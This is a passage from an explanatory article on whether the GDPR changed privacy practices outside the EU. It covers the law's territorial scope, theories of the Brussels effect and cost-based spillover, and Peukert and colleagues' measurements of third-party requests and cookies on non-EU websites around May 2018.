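# Did the GDPR change privacy practices outside the EU? Evidence from websites, cookies and US consumer terms

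## What the GDPR requires, whom it covers, and how influence beyond it can be measured

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the European Union's general law on the handling of personal data. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It replaced a 1995 directive that each member state had to write into its own national law. The GDPR instead binds companies directly throughout the EU.

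The GDPR is also the usual example of the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU without any treaty requiring it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described the idea under that name in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. The effect is de jure when other governments pass laws modelled on EU law, and de facto when companies follow EU rules in places where no law obliges them to. Suppose a shop in a US state lets its American customers delete their data. The effect is de jure if the shop is obeying a state law that copied the right to deletion from the GDPR. It is de facto if there is no such law and the shop is simply extending to Americans what it had to build for Europeans. People who forecast the reach of newer EU laws, such as the AI Act, often assume that the GDPR had a large de facto effect. Researchers have tested whether it did since 2018.

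### What a company has to do

Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable living person. This includes names, locations and online identifiers such as the number a cookie stores in a browser, so a company can hold personal data on someone without knowing their name.

A company may process such data only if it has one of the six legal bases listed in Article 6. A commercial website will mostly rely on the user's consent, on the need to perform a contract with the user, or on its own "legitimate interests", which count only where the user's interests and rights do not outweigh them. Consent must be free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that users do not consent by leaving a pre-ticked box ticked.

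Users also have rights against the company. They can ask whether it holds data on them and receive a copy (access). They can demand deletion on several grounds, for instance if the company no longer needs the data or they withdraw the consent it relied on (erasure). Where the processing is automated and rests on consent or a contract, they can get the data they supplied in a machine-readable format and take it to a competitor (portability). They can object to processing that rests on legitimate interests, and the company must always honor an objection to direct marketing. It normally has one month to respond to a request.

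Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them: who it is, its purposes and legal basis for using the data, who will receive the data, how long it will keep the data, which rights they have, and that they may complain to a regulator. These items are specific enough that researchers can search for them in privacy policies as signs of the GDPR's influence.

The GDPR's fines gave companies a reason to pay attention. Before the GDPR, the maximum fine ranged from €12,000 to €600,000 depending on the member state, according to *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022). Regulators can now impose up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, the conditions for consent or users' rights. For lesser breaches the maximum is €10 million or 2%. A group with a turnover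 of €50 billion risks a fine of up to €2 billion, even if Europeans account for a small part of its business.

The rule that websites must ask before placing cookies comes from the ePrivacy Directive, which is older than the GDPR. Since a revision in 2009, the directive has required consent for storing or reading information on a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested or serves only to transmit a communication. The GDPR added larger fines, a wider territorial reach and a stricter definition of consent, which the directive adopts by cross-reference. Any changes sites made to their cookies in May 2018 were therefore partly late compliance with the 2009 rule.

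EU lawmakers are now revising both laws. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October in a Council of the EU press release, *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and change the rules on third-party cookies, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). Nothing has become law yet, and Cornelißen expects the Parliament's own position around February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The studies of the GDPR's reach all concern the rules as they have stood since 2018.

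### Where the law applies and where it stops

Article 3 of the GDPR defines its territorial scope. Peukert and colleagues reduce it to four cases, based on where the website and its users are.

| | Website in the EU | Website outside the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the EU | GDPR applies (Article 3(1)) | GDPR applies if the site targets or monitors these users (Article 3(2)) |
| Users outside the EU | GDPR applies (Article 3(1)) | GDPR does not apply |

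Whether the GDPR applies does not depend on the user's nationality. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019), the common interpretation of the EU's data protection authorities, give examples. The GDPR covers a French company that runs a car-sharing app only for customers in Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, because the company processes the data as part of its activities in France. It also covers a Turkish website that prints family photo albums, accepts euros and delivers to France, Germany and the Benelux countries, because the site plainly seeks European customers. It does not cover an American news app that accepts only dollars and targets only the American market, even when an American tourist opens it in Europe.

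A de facto effect can be tested cleanly only on non-EU sites dealing with non-EU users. A French app that deletes a Moroccan's data on request is obeying the GDPR, and so is a Turkish printing company that informs Germans about their rights. But when an American site changes how it treats Americans, something other than a requirement of EU law must explain the change.

The test applies to each processing activity separately, so the GDPR can cover only some of what an organisation does. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a university in Zurich. The GDPR does not cover its master's admissions, which are open to everyone and not advertised in the EU, but it does cover its summer courses, which the university promotes at German and Austrian universities. Similarly, an American platform with users on both continents owes GDPR duties only to its European users. It can apply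 one standard to everyone, to save costs or please customers, or it can differentiate between EU and non-EU users by law, place or product version.

In practice, it is hard to tell which sites target Europeans. A site does not do so merely because they can open it. The Board looks for signs of intent, such as naming an EU country in the offer, using a European language or currency that is not used in the seller's own country, having a ".de" address, advertising to a European audience, or delivering to member states. A single sign may prove little, so regulators have to weigh the signs together, case by case. An American shop that writes in English, charges in dollars and ships anywhere in the world, for example, is hard to classify.

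Monitoring is even harder to judge, and it matters for the evidence on cookies because the cookies researchers count can affect whether the GDPR applies to a site. The Board says that behavioural advertising and tracking through cookies can amount to monitoring, but that not all online data collection does. It depends on the purpose, especially any later profiling. An Ohio newspaper that sells no subscriptions in Europe might therefore come under the GDPR for its few European readers if the advertising cookies on its pages are used to profile them.

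The GDPR may require American companies with offices in Europe to protect their non-European customers too. Article 3(1) covers data processing that belongs to the activities of an "establishment" in the EU, wherever the people concerned are, and an establishment can be very small, in some circumstances a single employee. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), notes that there is little case law on whether this could oblige a mostly non-European business to protect its non-European customers. He thinks it unlikely where the customer, the headquarters and the business units involved are all outside the EU, and cites a 2019 judgment in a dispute between Google and the French regulator, in which the Court of Justice was reluctant to extend GDPR rights that far.

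Companies had to choose how to respond before much of this was clear. The Board adopted a draft of its guidelines on 16 November 2018, almost six months after the GDPR began to apply, opened it to public consultation a week later, and adopted the final version in November 2019. Peukert and colleagues followed websites from May 2017 to November 2018, so nearly everything they observed happened before companies had even the draft. An American site that removed trackers in summer 2018 may have adopted a European standard knowing it didn't have to, or because its lawyers feared that it did. The data would look the same in both cases. Excess caution is still influence beyond the law's actual scope, but one would expect it to fade as regulators and courts settle the boundary, whereas a company that had found a single standard cheaper would have no reason to go back.

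### Third-party requests and cookies

Much of the evidence comes from watching web pages load. When someone opens a page, the browser first fetches it from the publisher's server. The page's code usually contains instructions to fetch further items, such as scripts, images, videos or advertisements, many of them from other companies' servers. A request to another company's server is called a third-party request. It reveals the visitor's internet address to that company, and often which site they are visiting.

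When a page loads an item from an outside server, that server may also send a third-party cookie, a small file that typically contains a unique identifier. The browser stores the cookie and returns it with later requests to the same server. Suppose a reader opens a low-salt recipe on a site that loads an advertisement, and the advertising company's server sets a cookie with the identifier 7F3A. The next day, the reader opens an article about mortgage rates on a news site that uses the same company. The browser sends 7F3A again, so the company can link the two interests without knowing the reader's name. A request doesn't always set a cookie, however. A page may contact an outside server only to load a font. Counts of requests and counts of cookies therefore measure different things, and the same law can affect them differently.

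The GDPR gives website owners a reason to drop outside providers that process data, since dropping a provider removes the legal risk that comes with using it. As Peukert and colleagues explain, a site remains liable when it hands data processing to an outside provider. It has to tell users about the transfer and make sure the provider complies, and it may share responsibility for the provider's violations.

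Researchers can record requests and cookies with a program that visits thousands of sites. The results depend on the vantage point, which is the country the program visits from. Websites can infer a visitor's location from the internet address and routinely adjust what they load, so a crawl from Germany may not show what a site does when someone visits from Chicago.

### What American law required anyway

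To tell whether the GDPR caused a change, one has to know what companies would have done without it. During the years the main studies cover, the United States had no general federal privacy law. Frankenreiter writes that American businesses may by default collect, use and share customers' information as they like, except in fields such as credit reporting and education. Most large sites still publish a privacy policy, because a 2003 California statute or the suppliers of their third-party tools require one.

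The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat a company's failure to keep the promises in its published policy as a deceptive practice. In April 2018, Facebook announced that it would use facial recognition only for users who had turned the feature on. Users in the EU did have to opt in, but according to the US government's complaint, the feature was on automatically for many Americans. This was part of the alleged misconduct that Facebook settled with the FTC in 2019 for $5 billion. Because the agency's privacy cases have concentrated on broken promises and other deceptive or unfair conduct, a company that promises little faces less risk of enforcement.

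Since 2020, state laws have made it harder to attribute American companies' privacy practices to the GDPR. The California Consumer Privacy Act took effect that year and gave Californians rights against businesses that collect information on them, and by 2022 a few other states had passed similar laws. A company that put a deletion form on its American site in 2020 may have been complying with California's act. If so, the form is not evidence of a de facto effect, and it is evidence of a de jure effect only to the extent that Californian legislators drew on the GDPR. This problem is smaller for studies whose data end before 2020 than for later ones, although companies could have prepared for the Californian act in advance. The observations of Peukert and colleagues end in November 2018, and Frankenreiter's, which cover the privacy policies of 693 websites, end in October 2019.

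Even in 2018 there was no proper control group because, as Frankenreiter points out, any website in the world might have reacted to the GDPR. Instead, he compares changes to privacy policies around May 2018 with those in other periods, and checks whether the new text contains what Article 13 requires. Neither method rules out another cause, but it is hard to think of one that would lead an American company to start telling its users about data portability and complaints to a supervisory authority in that particular month.

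### Conduct, policy and enforceable rights

Studies also measure different outcomes. Some record the requests a site triggers in the browser, the cookies it sets and the consent notice it shows. Others examine the company's privacy policy. A lawyer would ask what a user can enforce, and against which company. Any of these can change without the others changing.

A site can remove an advertising script without changing its privacy policy. Frankenreiter concedes that his method would miss such a change, and that this is the kind of change Peukert and colleagues found among sites outside the GDPR's scope. A policy can also change without changing the rights of American users. Around May 2018, the image-sharing service Pinterest added rights to access, correct, delete and move one's data to its American privacy policy, but introduced them with the words "If you're an EEA user". (The EEA, or European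 Economic Area, consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.) An EU-only clause of this kind gives German and American users different rights under the same policy. A researcher who measured only how much text had changed, or how often GDPR terms appeared, would have recorded a strong response to EU law even though American users had gained nothing from the new rights.

People protected by the GDPR can enforce their rights by complaining to a national regulator, suing in the courts of the country where they live, and claiming compensation. If an American company voluntarily promises Americans the same treatment, the GDPR gives them none of these remedies. They may have a claim in contract, though legal scholars dispute whether a privacy notice is a contract. The FTC may also act, though some researchers doubt its deterrent effect. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise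 more easily than it can escape a legal duty.

Frankenreiter considers privacy policies a fairly good proxy for what companies do with data. Companies that treat users worse than they promised risk legal action, and the privacy professionals he spoke to dismissed the idea that firms with EU-only clauses quietly grant the same rights to everyone. But these interviews were informal, and the Facebook case shows that a large company can keep its promises to users in one region but not in another. Browser measurements are better evidence of conduct, but only until the data reach a server. Outside researchers mostly cannot see what the company then stores, combines or sells.

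## Why a company might give non-EU users the same protection

Complying with the GDPR costs money, and American law did not require companies to spend it on American customers. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gives the best-known explanation of why some might do so anyway, which is that companies apply EU rules abroad because it is profitable. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), a shorter version of the same article, lists five conditions for this: market size, regulatory capacity, stringent standards, inelastic targets and non-divisibility. Bradford kept these conditions in her 2020 book.

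### Bradford's five conditions

Market size matters because a foreign company will adapt to EU rules only if its European customers are worth more to it than the cost of adapting. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable car parts hardly affected them, whereas Japanese and Korean carmakers had to adjust. The big internet companies are in the same position as the Japanese carmakers. Schwartz (2019), in *Global Data Privacy*, cites June 2017 figures showing that 17.3% of Facebook's users were in Europe, compared with 13.3% in North America.

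A government that can't enforce its rules gains little influence from a large market, so Bradford adds regulatory capacity as a condition. This means having institutions with the expertise, resources and legal powers to make companies comply. For privacy, these institutions are mainly the national data protection authorities.

The EU must also prefer strict standards, because a company that wants one standard for all its markets has to pick the strictest. Applying the EU's rule to Americans is easy where American law has no rule of its own. For example, a company that has to delete Germans' data on request under EU law can generally do the same for Americans without breaking American law. If two laws are each stricter on different points, the company has to follow the stricter rule on each point, so its single standard ends up stricter than either government required.

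Bradford calls a target inelastic if it cannot move out of the regulator's reach. Capital is elastic, because traders could take their business elsewhere if the EU taxed financial transactions. Consumers are inelastic because they mostly stay where they are. If a social network moved its servers and European head office from Dublin to Singapore, the GDPR would still cover the service it offers to users in Italy.

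These four conditions explain why foreign companies follow EU rules when they deal with Europeans. Whether a company treats everyone else the same way depends on a further condition, non-divisibility, which means that the company cannot separate its markets or that separating them costs more than it saves. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book, Bradford (2021) says that this condition explains the most in the theory. It comes in three forms.

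Legal non-divisibility is clearest in mergers. When the EU prohibited General Electric's $42 billion takeover of Honeywell, the merger could not go ahead anywhere, although the American authorities had cleared it. Privacy has no close equivalent, since a company can lawfully delete a German's data and keep an American's. Bradford puts privacy mainly under technical non-divisibility. She wrote in 2014 that Google had to adjust its operations worldwide because it had difficulty isolating the data it collected in the EU. In 2021 she pointed to the GDPR's principle of "privacy by design", under which companies must build data protection into a product from the start. A company that designs a product only once will design it for the strictest regulator. Economic non-divisibility depends on scale. A small online shop could keep separate databases for Europeans and Americans and train its staff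 to handle them differently, but a single procedure may be cheaper.

Bradford accepts that the effect fails where companies can divide their markets cheaply. An employer can pay different wages in each country, and film distributors long sold DVDs that played only in one region. She also notes that technical barriers give companies a reason to invent ways around them, and on the internet companies largely have. Frankenreiter points out that early writers thought online services could not tell where their customers were, but location technology has since made this routine. A shop that delivers goods or takes card payments has even better information about where its customers are. Technical non-divisibility is therefore a weak explanation for anything a website shows or promises to visitors, though it may still hold for data deep inside a company's systems. Where it doesn't hold, the theory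 depends on how much it costs a company to treat EU and non-EU users differently.

### Cost and other motives

Frankenreiter uses the term "Cost-Based California Effects" only for cases in which a company applies the strictest standard everywhere because of the cost of differentiation. (The name refers to California's strict emission rules, which supposedly led carmakers to sell cleaner cars across the United States.) He illustrates it with a company that sells plastic widgets in two countries. One country decides plastic is a health hazard and requires steel, which is more expensive. People in the other country are unwilling to pay more for steel. The company would normally sell steel widgets in the first country and plastic ones in the second, but if making both is expensive, it may sell steel widgets to everyone.

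Now suppose that many people in the second country would pay extra for steel widgets. The company would sell steel widgets there even if making both kinds cost nothing extra. Frankenreiter calls this voluntary compliance. A researcher who only counted steel widgets could not tell the two cases apart, and Frankenreiter complains that much of the literature, including Bradford's book, treats them interchangeably.

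The difference matters for judging the effect. Under a cost-based effect, people in the second country can end up paying for a standard they did not want and the company would rather not have offered them. Their legislature chose not to require steel, but that choice no longer determines what they can buy. Under voluntary compliance, the company and its customers as a group are better off. The company can still sell plastic to customers who prefer it, and can more easily reverse its decision. For privacy, a cost-based effect might hurt an American who would accept more tracking for a cheaper service.

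According to Frankenreiter, Bradford answers that the foreign rules the EU overrides may be too permissive or too weakly enforced. Frankenreiter grants that this can happen, for example when companies are better organised than the consumers a law would protect. Someone who thinks American privacy law is too lax for that reason could welcome a cost-based effect even though Americans didn't vote for it.

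A company might voluntarily give Americans better privacy because they would reward it for doing so, but that doesn't explain why it waited for the EU to act. Frankenreiter offers three reasons. Customers can't easily check how a company handles their data, so a law enforced by regulators can assure them that it is handled properly. A new law can also make people elsewhere care about a problem they had ignored. Finally, much of the expense may be a one-off. Once a company has built a deletion tool for Europeans, it can offer the tool to Americans at little extra cost, although the American market alone would not have justified building it.

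### The decision as a formula

A formula shows how cost and demand combine. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented. Take a company that already complies with the GDPR for its EU users and has to decide how to treat everyone else. Let F be the fixed yearly cost of running two versions of its service and N the number of non-EU users. Let m be the yearly profit it loses per non-EU user under EU rules, and g the yearly profit it gains per user because people trust it more. The company extends EU treatment if

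F ≥ N(m − g)

A company saves a fixed amount, F, by running one version for all users, but it gives up m − g for each non-EU user, where m is the advertising revenue it loses and g is what it gains from trust. Suppose F is $200,000, m is 15 cents and g is 5 cents, so the company gives up 10 cents per user. The saving and the loss are equal at 2 million non-EU users. A company with 500,000 such users would give up $50,000 to save $200,000, so it would extend the protection to them. A company with 30 million would give up $3 million to save the same amount, so it would keep separate versions.

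If g is larger than m, the right side is negative, so the company extends EU treatment whatever its size, even if F is zero. This is voluntary compliance, whereas a cost-based effect requires m to be larger than g, so that the company would differentiate if it could do so for free.

Frankenreiter derives two predictions from this kind of reasoning. Smaller companies should extend EU treatment to other users more often than larger ones, and so should companies that do a large share of their business in the EU. Suppose two companies each have 4 million users and the same costs as above. One has 60% of its users in the EU and 1.6 million elsewhere, so extending EU treatment costs it $160,000, less than the $200,000 it saves. The other has 20% of its users in the EU, so extending EU treatment would cost it $320,000, and it treats the two groups differently.

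Both predictions assume that the company keeps serving Europeans. A small American site with few European readers could block them instead. The size prediction also assumes that F does not grow much with the company. A group with dozens of products might have to split each one into EU and non-EU versions, and then its size would matter less.

The cost account also predicts that companies will extend some duties to non-EU users more often than others, because F depends on the duty. To confine the right to deletion to Europeans, a company needs a sentence in its privacy policy and some way to check where a request comes from. If that costs $5,000 and extending the right costs $0.10 per non-EU user, only companies with up to 50,000 such users would extend it. Maintaining two designs of a website, or recording the origin of every item in a shared database, costs more. Duties that a company builds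 into such systems should therefore reach Americans more often than rights it can limit with an EU-only clause. This prediction is less certain, however, because m varies too. Few people may ever ask for deletion, so granting everyone the right could cost very little. At $0.01 per user, the threshold rises from 50,000 to 500,000.

### What other explanations predict

If companies extend protection for their reputation, the type of customer should matter more than the cost of treating EU and non-EU users differently. Dating sites have more to gain from promising privacy than sites that sell garden furniture. Frankenreiter suggests that people may also worry more about companies they see as powerful, in which case the largest companies would gain most. Companies with this motive would probably advertise the extra protection and favour rights that customers can see. Bradford herself recognises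 the motive. She said in 2021 that some firms cannot risk signalling to other customers that they look after Europeans better.

Frankenreiter suggests that large companies may instead have extended GDPR-style rights to convince American regulators and the public that the United States needed no new privacy law. This motive would apply mainly to companies already under heavy public criticism, and they would have less reason to keep their promises once Congress lost interest or passed a law anyway.

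Companies might also adopt a single standard because they fear EU sanctions. A company that sorts its users by location will sometimes mistake a European for an American, and treating everyone alike avoids that risk. Large companies have more to lose from such a mistake because the maximum fine can rise with worldwide turnover. Companies with many EU users also have more to lose, so either fear or cost could explain why they extend protection to other users. Company size is a better way to tell the explanations apart, because a cost-based effect should be strongest among small companies, while fear of sanctions and concern for reputation both give large companies more reason to extend protection.

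The habits of compliance staff might matter more than any calculation. The legal scholars Meg Leta Jones and Margot Kaminski, whom Frankenreiter cites, think companies may not grant individual rights to people outside the EU but are more likely to apply their internal compliance routines to non-EU data. A privacy team that reviews every new European product for risks may come to see this as good practice and do the same for American products. The effect should be strongest in companies with large privacy departments, and outsiders would see little of it. It would also be hard to distinguish from a cost-based effect, since using one internal procedure for all products saves money.

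Researchers have since tested some of these predictions on companies' privacy policies, but claims of a worldwide effect came first.

### Early claims of a global standard

The idea that companies would have to apply European privacy standards everywhere is older than the GDPR. Frankenreiter traces it to a 2000 article by Gregory Shaffer, who expected businesses to find it hard in practice to treat Europeans' and Americans' data differently. In a 2006 book, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu cited Microsoft, which had changed its Passport login system worldwide, rather than only in Europe, after European objections. They also expected customers elsewhere to resent getting less privacy than Europeans.

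By 2018 this had become the conventional view. Schwartz describes how commentators greeted the GDPR as a law for the whole world. He agrees that, by Bradford's conditions, much evidence points to a de facto effect. But that evidence, such as Facebook's European user base and the EU's network of regulators, concerns the conditions themselves. It gives reasons to expect an effect but doesn't show that companies changed how they treated anyone outside Europe. Schwartz also quotes the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, who said that US companies had already invested billions of dollars to comply. The companies could have spent all of that money on their European customers. Schwartz thinks the theory of unilateral market power is incomplete. He concludes from the EU's negotiations with Japan and the United States over data transfers that the EU's model also spread because the EU was flexible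 and other countries found its ideas attractive.

Rustad and Koenig went further in *Towards a Global Data Privacy Standard* (2019), arguing that the GDPR's core principles were rapidly becoming a de facto global standard. They wrote that companies could save money by adopting one privacy policy instead of several, and that Microsoft was extending GDPR protection to everyone. However, their empirical study surveyed national laws, which is evidence of a de jure effect. They also stressed that the GDPR had borrowed from the United States. For instance, all fifty states already required companies to tell people about security breaches, so a company that warned American customers of a breach after 2018 was not necessarily following Europe.

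Frankenreiter observes that most of the evidence for a de facto effect was anecdotal and came from announcements by a few famous companies. Facebook promised its new protections to everyone "no matter where you live" in April 2018, and Google announced changes in May. Bradford's book also relied on such cases, though she acknowledged that the effect was not universal. Even if the companies kept every promise, their cases are poor evidence that companies extend protection because a single version is cheaper to run. A company that lost $0.10 a year on each of 200 million non-EU users would need to save $20 million a year by running a single version just to break even. These companies also had the most to gain from good publicity.

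## Third-party technology on websites inside and outside the EU

To learn how companies in general treated people outside the EU after May 2018, researchers had to observe many companies rather than rely on announcements by Facebook and Google. Peukert and colleagues counted the outside servers that web pages contact as they load, which are easy to count, and describe their results as the first large-scale evidence of a Brussels effect in privacy law. They found that even non-EU sites with no apparent EU audience contacted about 2% fewer outside servers just after the GDPR began to apply, though the drop was mostly temporary. Estimates of how much of the drop the GDPR caused depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the law, and studies with other designs make different assumptions.

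### How Peukert and colleagues measured the change

Peukert and colleagues used data from HTTP Archive, a non-profit project that regularly loads the homepages of popular websites in an automated browser and logs every request. Their data cover 33 crawls between May 2017 and November 2018, 21 before the GDPR applied and 12 after. They kept only the 110,706 hosts that appeared throughout this period. A host is an address such as www.example.com, and one company can own several. They needed a fixed set because HTTP Archive switched to a new list of sites on 1 July 2018, which could have changed the average across all its sites even if no individual site had changed.

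A homepage contacted an average of 15.6 outside domains per crawl, of which 6.7 set a cookie. Repeated calls to the same domain counted once. The cookie count is closer to what the GDPR regulates, because third-party cookies are usually used to recognise a browser.

The GDPR's scope depends on where a site and its users are, so Peukert and colleagues sorted the hosts by both. They treated a site as European if the business database Crunchbase listed an EU headquarters or the domain's registration record named an EU owner. They assumed it had an EU audience if its address ended in .eu or an EU country code, if it used an official EU language other than English, or if the web analytics firm Alexa ranked it among the sites visited in at least one EU country. About 62% of the hosts had neither an EU owner nor any sign of an EU audience, so the GDPR should not apply to these "uncovered" sites.

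The crawler visited websites from the United States. According to older HTTP Archive documentation, its test machines were in a data centre in Redwood City, California, and Peukert and colleagues also give California as the location. In 2020, HTTP Archive used machines in California and Oregon, and today it runs its tests from Google data centres across the country. The data therefore show only how each site behaved when visited from the United States. A German newspaper that removed trackers for German readers but kept them for Americans would appear not to have changed.

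Peukert and colleagues then looked for a jump at the moment the GDPR began to apply. They could not simply compare averages before and after, because websites had been adding outside services for two decades and the number would probably have kept rising without a new law. Written for one group of sites, their model is

log(Dᵢₜ + 1) = μᵢ + βt + δPostₜ + γ(t × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

Dᵢₜ is the number of outside domains that site i contacted at time t. Postₜ is 0 before 25 May 2018 and 1 afterwards. Each site has its own constant, μᵢ, which accounts for lasting differences between sites. β is the trend before the GDPR, and γ is the change in the trend afterwards. With time counted from 25 May, δ is the jump on that day. εᵢₜ is the variation the model does not explain. Adding 1 to Dᵢₜ keeps sites with no outside domains in the calculation, since zero has no logarithm.

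### The drop in May 2018

The model gives these immediate changes for the four groups:

| Site and audience | Hosts | Would the GDPR cover a visit from California? | Third-party domains | Third-party domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU site, EU audience | 21,527 | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, non-EU audience | 7,600 | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU site, EU audience | 12,973 | No | −4.5% | −7.0% |
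| Non-EU site, non-EU audience | 68,567 | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The percentages come from δ. For the uncovered sites in the last row, δ is −0.0220, and e^−0.0220 is about 0.978, so D + 1 fell by 2.2%. These sites contacted an average of 15.3 outside domains before the GDPR. A site with that number would have lost between 0.3 and 0.4 of a domain, with D + 1 falling from 16.3 to 15.9. The same calculation for cookies gives a loss of about a quarter of a domain.

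The estimate is statistically precise because the group contains so many sites, with a 90% confidence interval of −2.4% to −2.0%. But the interval accounts only for random variation, not for the possibility that something other than the GDPR affected websites in late May 2018.

Peukert and colleagues treat only the last row as a test of the Brussels effect, because the GDPR can apply to non-EU sites that serve Europeans. But it applies to those sites only when they deal with people in the EU, and the crawler was in California. For example, EU law did not require a Canadian shop that delivers to France to remove a tracker from the page it showed to Californians. The 4.5% drop in the third row is therefore also evidence of a de facto effect, and it is twice as large as the drop among sites the GDPR does not cover.

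The third row is also the better test of the cost-based explanation, because the Canadian shop already has to comply for its EU users, whereas a site with no European users has no separate group to treat differently. The larger drop among sites with an EU audience is what one would expect if some owners removed a script for all visitors instead of building a version that checked each visitor's location.

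Changes on sites the GDPR didn't cover need another explanation. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some owners may have expected their own countries to pass similar laws, or may have wanted to keep open the option of entering the EU market later. Some probably worried about occasional European visitors, because the law's scope was unclear. Other owners may have done nothing. An advertising script can contact other servers, so when an advertising company drops a partner, the number of third-party domains can fall on thousands of sites without any decision by their owners. This would still be an effect of the GDPR outside the EU, but it would come from a few suppliers and be little evidence of how American website owners respond to European law.

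The pattern of losses among third-party providers is consistent with the GDPR being the cause. Peukert and colleagues matched third-party domains to an industry directory of privacy policies from September 2017. After the GDPR, providers that had said they collected personal data received about 6% fewer requests, while the others saw no significant change. A purely technical change in how websites load would not obviously have affected providers of personal-data services more than others. Google lost fewer sites than its competitors and so gained market share. These figures combine sites inside and outside the EU, so they don't prove that the same pattern holds among sites the GDPR doesn't cover.

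### Mostly smaller sites

Less popular sites account for most of the drop. Peukert and colleagues estimated a separate effect for the 599 sites in their sample that ranked among the world's thousand most visited. Among non-EU sites with an EU audience, the popular ones contacted about 1% fewer outside domains after the GDPR, while the rest contacted 4.6% fewer. Among uncovered sites, the estimate for the popular ones is a rise of about 1.5%, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change or the same small drop as elsewhere.

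The most visited sites reacted least, as the cost-based explanation predicts, whereas fear of sanctions and concern for reputation should both have affected the largest companies most.

But the evidence would fit equally well if small sites overreacted because they knew less. Large publishers can afford lawyers to check their providers and negotiate contracts, whereas the owner of a small site who worries about legal risk may just delete the script. Popularity is also only a rough measure of company size, since a large manufacturer can have a little-visited website. Finally, the most visited sites were probably better at telling Californian visitors from German ones, so they may have made large changes that the crawler missed.

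### The months after May 2018

The number of outside domains soon began to rise again in all four groups. By mid-November 2018, non-EU sites with an EU audience were back at the level just before the GDPR, and uncovered sites were well above it. Uncovered sites contacted an average of 15.7 outside domains over the whole period after the GDPR, up from 15.3 in the year before. Despite the drop in May, the browser of an American who mainly used American sites therefore sent requests to slightly more outside companies after the GDPR than before it.

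By contrast, the number of outside domains that set cookies stayed down in the three groups to which the GDPR can apply. On uncovered sites, it returned to roughly its level before the GDPR and stayed there until October 2018. Because the number had been rising earlier, it may still have been below its old trend, but the six months of data are too short to measure that gap reliably.

After October, the number of cookie-setting domains fell in all four groups. On 17 September, Apple had released Safari 12, which blocked third-party cookies used to track people across websites, and Mozilla released a version of Firefox with stronger tracking protection in late October. HTTP Archive's crawler used Chrome, so the new browsers could not have directly reduced the number of cookies it recorded. Peukert and colleagues suspect that websites or their suppliers changed their technology in response to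 the new browsers.

Google in September 2017, Microsoft in January 2018 and Facebook in October 2018 each introduced ways to set their cookies through the domain of the site the user was visiting. Such cookies do not count as third-party cookies, although they can serve much the same purpose. A fall in third-party cookies in late 2018 could therefore mean that companies tracked people less or that they tracked them in a way the crawler did not count. Because this fall could have happened without the GDPR or any other law, the change in May 2018 is better evidence of the GDPR's effect than the level at the end of the year.

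The quick rebound suggests that sites not covered by the GDPR acted more out of caution than to save money, since a site that had adopted a single, cheaper standard would have had little reason to go back. But providers keep launching new services, and sites may have added those while leaving the old ones out. The total number of domains doesn't show whether old providers returned or new ones replaced them.

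### Other possible causes

Peukert and colleagues had no untreated group, so they compared each group with its own earlier trend, and they acknowledge that this does not support strong causal claims. They infer the law's effect from timing, since the trend was steady for a year and then changed when the law began to apply. Any other change that affected websites in the same weeks could have produced the same result.

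The most obvious alternative explanation for the fall in third-party requests is the Cambridge Analytica scandal. On 17 March 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and website owners might have removed Facebook's tools in response. To check this, Peukert and colleagues counted requests to Facebook's domains separately. These requests fell after the revelations in the three groups of websites to which the GDPR can apply, but not among sites outside its scope. In all groups they fell much more after 25 May, when the GDPR took effect. Requests to other companies' domains also dropped in May, which a scandal about Facebook would not easily explain. The scandal may still have made people in the industry more nervous about data, and so more inclined to act on the GDPR.

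Peukert and colleagues found no significant change on piracy sites, whose owners operate in a legal grey area and are unlikely to worry about data protection. This is some evidence against a technical cause that affected the whole web, though piracy sites may use different advertising companies from other sites. Websites also changed little when the EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and reacted only when regulators could start imposing fines.

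Some sites may also have been put in the wrong group. An American site that is in English, uses a .com address and has a few thousand European readers may not appear in Alexa's national rankings, and would then count as uncovered. Such errors could explain the whole 2.2% average drop only if almost half of the 68,567 sites were in the wrong group. This assumes that truly uncovered sites did not react at all, and that misclassified ones reacted like the other non-EU sites with an EU audience, by 4.5%. Almost half is a large share, although many American sites do have some European visitors.

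Even then, the crawler would have recorded how these sites treated an American, which the GDPR did not regulate. Misclassifying a site's audience makes it harder to say why the site changed, but the GDPR still didn't require the change. Misclassifying its owner is more serious, because the GDPR does cover American visitors to an EU company's site. Peukert and colleagues could find the headquarters of only 32% of the hosts and the registered owner's country for 86%. They repeated the analysis with 44 other ways of defining location and audience. The number of domains fell significantly in every model, and their main estimates were similar to or smaller than the alternatives.

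They also repeated the analysis with data from WhoTracks.me, which collects records from a browser extension and can separate US users from EU users. Sites reduced their contacts with outside providers for both groups, which makes it less likely that the result is due to a peculiarity of one crawler in California.

These checks make it fairly likely that the GDPR caused a drop on non-EU sites in May 2018. The 2.2% figure is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because an unrelated drop of even one percentage point at the same time would account for nearly half of it.

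### What a French visitor saw

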